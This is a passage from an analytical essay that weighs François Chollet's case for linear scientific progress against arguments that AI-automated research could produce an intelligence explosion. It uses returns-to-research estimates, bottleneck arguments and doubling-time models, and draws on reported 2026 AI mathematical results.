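| American TFP | about 1930–2022 | close to a straight line |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | uneven gains, no large trend |
| Variety of title phrases in physics | 1893–2009 | flat, then steep, then slower |
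| Average disruptiveness of papers | 1945–2010 | falling, by a disputed amount |

### Mathematics in 2026

Chollet also remarked that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. None of the studies above measures mathematics separately, but in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced a series of mathematical results that would stand out in any decade.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation and its computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI. Sophie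 Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI released solutions that same month to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization.

Famous open problems are a crude measure of progress, but mathematicians chose them before anyone could fit them to an argument about AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, including the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians solved one in the following 25 years. By this measure, mathematics sped up sharply in 2026. The speedup counts against Chollet's forecast that research would keep to its linear pace once AI began to improve it, though it does not refute what he said about the years from 1920 to 2017.

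A few months is too short a period to show what the new trend will be. The pace may keep rising, or it may level off after a jump, as productivity did after 1930. It may also fall back once AI has solved the problems that existing methods could reach. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, describes one such case, in which AI-assisted searches raised a record for elliptic curves from 29 to 32 using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture remain open.

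Research input also jumped. The company Axiom Math ran dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Telling whether theorems now take fewer resources to prove, or whether mathematics simply has far more labour available, would require figures for the computing power and staff time behind each result, including failed attempts.

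## Whether friction would limit research done by AI

Chollet argues that progress creates its own obstacles, so a system that improves itself also slows itself down. This argument does not depend on progress being linear. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared such a system to a device that measures its own acceleration and fires its engine in proportion. Air resistance would limit the device's speed. Without air, something else would, perhaps the speed of light.

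He sees the same pattern in science. The more researchers there are, the more time they spend keeping up with one another. Newcomers to quantum mechanics have to learn a huge amount before they can contribute. Experiments need ever more expensive equipment, because scientists have already run the easy ones. Whenever one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

The LessWrong commenter who disputed Chollet's remark about the usefulness of computers thought this was the one valid argument in the 2017 essay, and that the economist Robin Hanson had made it years earlier. But as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson doubted the narrower idea of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with one AI system starts with tiny resources and races ahead after a big innovation in software. Friction could prevent one team from getting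 ahead of the rest of the world and still allow the world's AI research as a whole to accelerate.

### Limits of researchers and limits of problems

Some of this friction comes from human researchers, and AI might avoid it. Replying for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains cannot hold all of science and that every newborn has to learn from scratch, whereas software can copy knowledge. He also attributed much of the difficulty of coordination to slow human speech. His example was a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, with four chess masters leading them. The game shows that adding people can bring little benefit, but it is weak evidence about research, where large groups often divide the work well.

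Even with faster communication, AIs doing research could duplicate one another's experiments, and some steps would have to wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore argues that an explosion also depends on how quickly new technology raises the limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel.

Yudkowsky argued that smart agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He also guessed that if the brains of AI researchers ran a thousand times as fast while they still used ordinary computers, progress might go 50 times as fast. Even this optimistic guess allows for a lot of friction, since 95% of the extra speed is lost.

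The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that AI would still face the main obstacle to research, which is that easy discoveries run out. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. He grants that AI copes better than people with large amounts of knowledge, but he calls the depletion of easy discoveries "a feature of problems, not agents". A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Part of that fall may come from stricter rules and larger trials rather than a shortage of ideas, but AI-designed drugs would have to pass those trials too.

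Thorstad's version of the bottleneck argument relies on the fact that if nine tenths of a computation can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Hardware also has slow steps, such as mining materials and building factories.

| Kind of friction | What human researchers add | What any researcher would face |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | slow speech, disagreements | duplicated work, steps that depend on other steps |
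| Training | each person learns the field from scratch | each new AI model takes time to train |
| Experiments | limited working hours, mistakes in running them | equipment, computing power, processes that take time |
| Finding the next discovery | narrow specialisation | the easy discoveries are gone |

### A pace that people choose

Chollet's 2019 suggestion that research resources adjust to keep progress linear weakens the case for a ceiling. If he was right, the historical record reflects how much societies chose to invest and doesn't show what they could have achieved by investing more.

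His explanation also accounts only for a recovery after investment falls. It doesn't explain why people would cut back if progress sped up, and a company that profits from faster AI research has good reason to spend more.

People could still decide to hold AI back. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that societies might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as they did with COVID restrictions. Growth could then stay close to exponential. This policy limit would last only as long as people maintained it.

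### How long each doubling takes

Whether friction prevents an explosion depends on how fast the friction grows compared with the AI's capacity for research. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which one AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AIs on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling, so progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though research became harder in this case too.

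The general rule uses the returns to research, r, which is how many times research capacity doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. Each doubling of capacity then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time required changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | If the first takes 12 months, the next three take | Growth of research capacity |
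|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 24, 48 and 96 months | linear |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12 and 12 months | exponential |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | faster than exponential |

This test avoids the dispute over units of progress because the feedback loop determines the unit, so nobody has to decide how significant a discovery is. Research capacity is the amount of research an AI can do in a month, so twice the capacity means twice the research.

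The table also provides an answer to Thorstad's argument that even slowly diminishing research productivity would greatly slow progress when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. With r at 2, the eleventh doubling takes 32 times as much effort as the first, but by then the AI can do 1,024 times as much research per month. Friction compounds faster than the AI's capacity to overcome it only when r is below 1.

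### Chollet's model of a self-improving AI

In his 2012 essay, Chollet modelled an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself, so that it works faster as its discoveries add up. But he also assumed that each discovery, for the same effort, has only a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before. If that fraction is a half and the first discovery is worth 100 points, the total can never pass 200. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and Chollet concluded that its progress would fall towards zero.

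Chollet took the fixed fraction from his simulation of researchers, but the simulation does not support it. Total impact in the simulation grows with the square root of total effort, so r is 0.5. Once the AI has doubled its knowledge, it works twice as fast, but each unit of work adds half as much. The two effects cancel out, so knowledge grows linearly without additional hardware. Chollet had thought that even linear progress would require exponentially growing computing power. Under the square-root law, if computing power doubled every two years, the yearly gain in knowledge would too, so growth would be exponential.

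Linear growth would still end when good discoveries ran out, as it does in Chollet's account. But he acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. How far an AI would get before good discoveries became scarce depends on how much remains to be discovered about intelligence. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human ability, since humans are probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

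### Estimates for AI software

Nobody can measure r for fully automated AI research yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from research by humans. They divide the rate at which software becomes more efficient, needing less computing power for the same result, by the rate at which research effort grows. For algorithms in general, they put median efficiency growth at 28% a year and workforce growth at roughly 7%, which gives an r of about 4.

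For fields closer to AI, they rely on Epoch AI's estimates, which measure effort by the number of researchers. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a basic type of logic problem. These estimates are very uncertain. Even for image recognition, which is better studied, the range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the value could be above or below 1.

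Such estimates already include the friction from human researchers. If human teams waste half their time on meetings, they make less progress per person, and the estimate of r is lower. An AI that coordinated and learned more easily would do better than the estimate, while one that needed more checking or duplicated more work would do worse.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Efficiency data leave out new abilities and some improvements developers make after training a model, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, which may explain part of the progress, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range covers every row of the table above, from linear growth to an explosion.

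Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If software efficiency at first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By their estimate, AI would become about 30 times as capable within a year, measured by how much thinking the same hardware can do.

### Experiments, data and computing power

The cut from 1–4 to 0.5–2 reflects a dispute about experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power, and a million AI systems doing research on today's hardware would each have very little. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that progress depends too much on growing computing power for the loop to sustain itself. He also describes AI research as messy, relying on intuition and on looking closely at data. He thinks AI systems are good at improving a clear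 score, but that this kind of work doesn't lead anyone to try something like GPT-3.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems doing research with plenty of time to think could also choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them, and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

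Eth and Davidson add that this might not be enough, because each increase in computing power may have made a new set of discoveries easy, those of algorithms that work only at that scale. If so, researchers on fixed hardware would use up one set and get no more. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether past advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, needed the growth in hardware that accompanied them, a question Eth and Davidson leave open.

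Lambert suggests a test based on how AI companies divide their computing power. If giving research slightly more of it produced extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research over serving customers. He expects them to give customers a growing share instead. But they could do that even if an explosion were possible later, because it would start only once AI could do all the research, and until then customers help pay for the hardware.

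Training data might be another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that some people expect it to lengthen the timelines of under a year that others have proposed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

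### The time each round takes

The r test treats improvement as continuous, although AI systems arrive one after another and a large model can take months to train. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the table's last row, the doublings come so quickly that capacity would reach infinity after about 41 months. Ord proves that, however much each round of improvement adds, growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

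Few people expect infinite capacity, but the result shows how a minimum time per round would shape growth. If each round multiplies capacity by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each round adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. A minimum training time could therefore produce Chollet's straight line, but only if improvements did not get bigger as the AI got better.

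Eth and Davidson think developers could keep shortening the rounds. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut a training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Ord doubts that this could continue indefinitely. He describes a possible sequence in which growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then stays exponential at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. A long enough record of such an explosion would look like Chollet's S-curve.

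Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion will follow, since they may rise or fall later. An r of 1.4 in image recognition therefore does not guarantee an explosion, and a fall in research productivity on computer chips does not rule one out.

AI research also doesn't have to explode to have large effects. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Tenfold is also the largest overall speed-up possible in Thorstad's example, where nine tenths of an algorithm's steps run faster, so a bottleneck that tight would still allow very rapid change.

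### AI in research today

People who work alongside AI cannot tell from that experience which bottlenecks would remain if AI did all the work. Better AI might remove the delays that occur when human reviewers cannot keep up with new code, but a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow would take two weeks for an AI as well. AI research has fewer delays like that than biology does, because most of its experiments run on computers.

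Leaders of AI companies say that the loop has begun. According to Transformer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that a takeoff towards fully automated AI research "is happening", and OpenAI's Sam Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic says its own work has moved from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files. These accounts show how much of the work AI has taken over, but not how much faster the research goes. If coding were half the work behind a new model, for example, even instant coding would only double the pace. The accounts also don't give r, because estimating it requires knowing how much faster the next model arrives, or how much better it is, for the effort that went into it.

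Lambert remains closer to Chollet. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he expects momentous changes within a few years but a trend that looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. One of his conditions for an explosion, that the loop runs without losing efficiency, is stricter than necessary. If r is 2, growth accelerates even though each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last.

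### Chollet's later work

Chollet now runs a laboratory, Ndea, that aims to speed up science with AI. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument in 2025 that making models larger does not enable them to solve unfamiliar problems, and that AI needs to combine deep learning's pattern recognition with a search for explicit programs. The system he proposes would keep a library of reusable ideas and add to it as it solved problems, so each solution could help with the next.

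His evidence came from his first ARC test. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 10% on it despite its size, while a specialised version of OpenAI's o3, which adapts to each problem as it works, matched human performance.

Ndea's aim is compatible with what Chollet said in 2019, when he accepted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and denied only that the acceleration would feed on itself and become explosive. It is harder to reconcile with his 2017 essay, where he wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If that were true, an AI as inventive as a human programmer would barely speed up AI research. Ndea assumes that a shortage of inventive problem-solvers is holding science back, and such an AI could work on AI research as well as other sciences.
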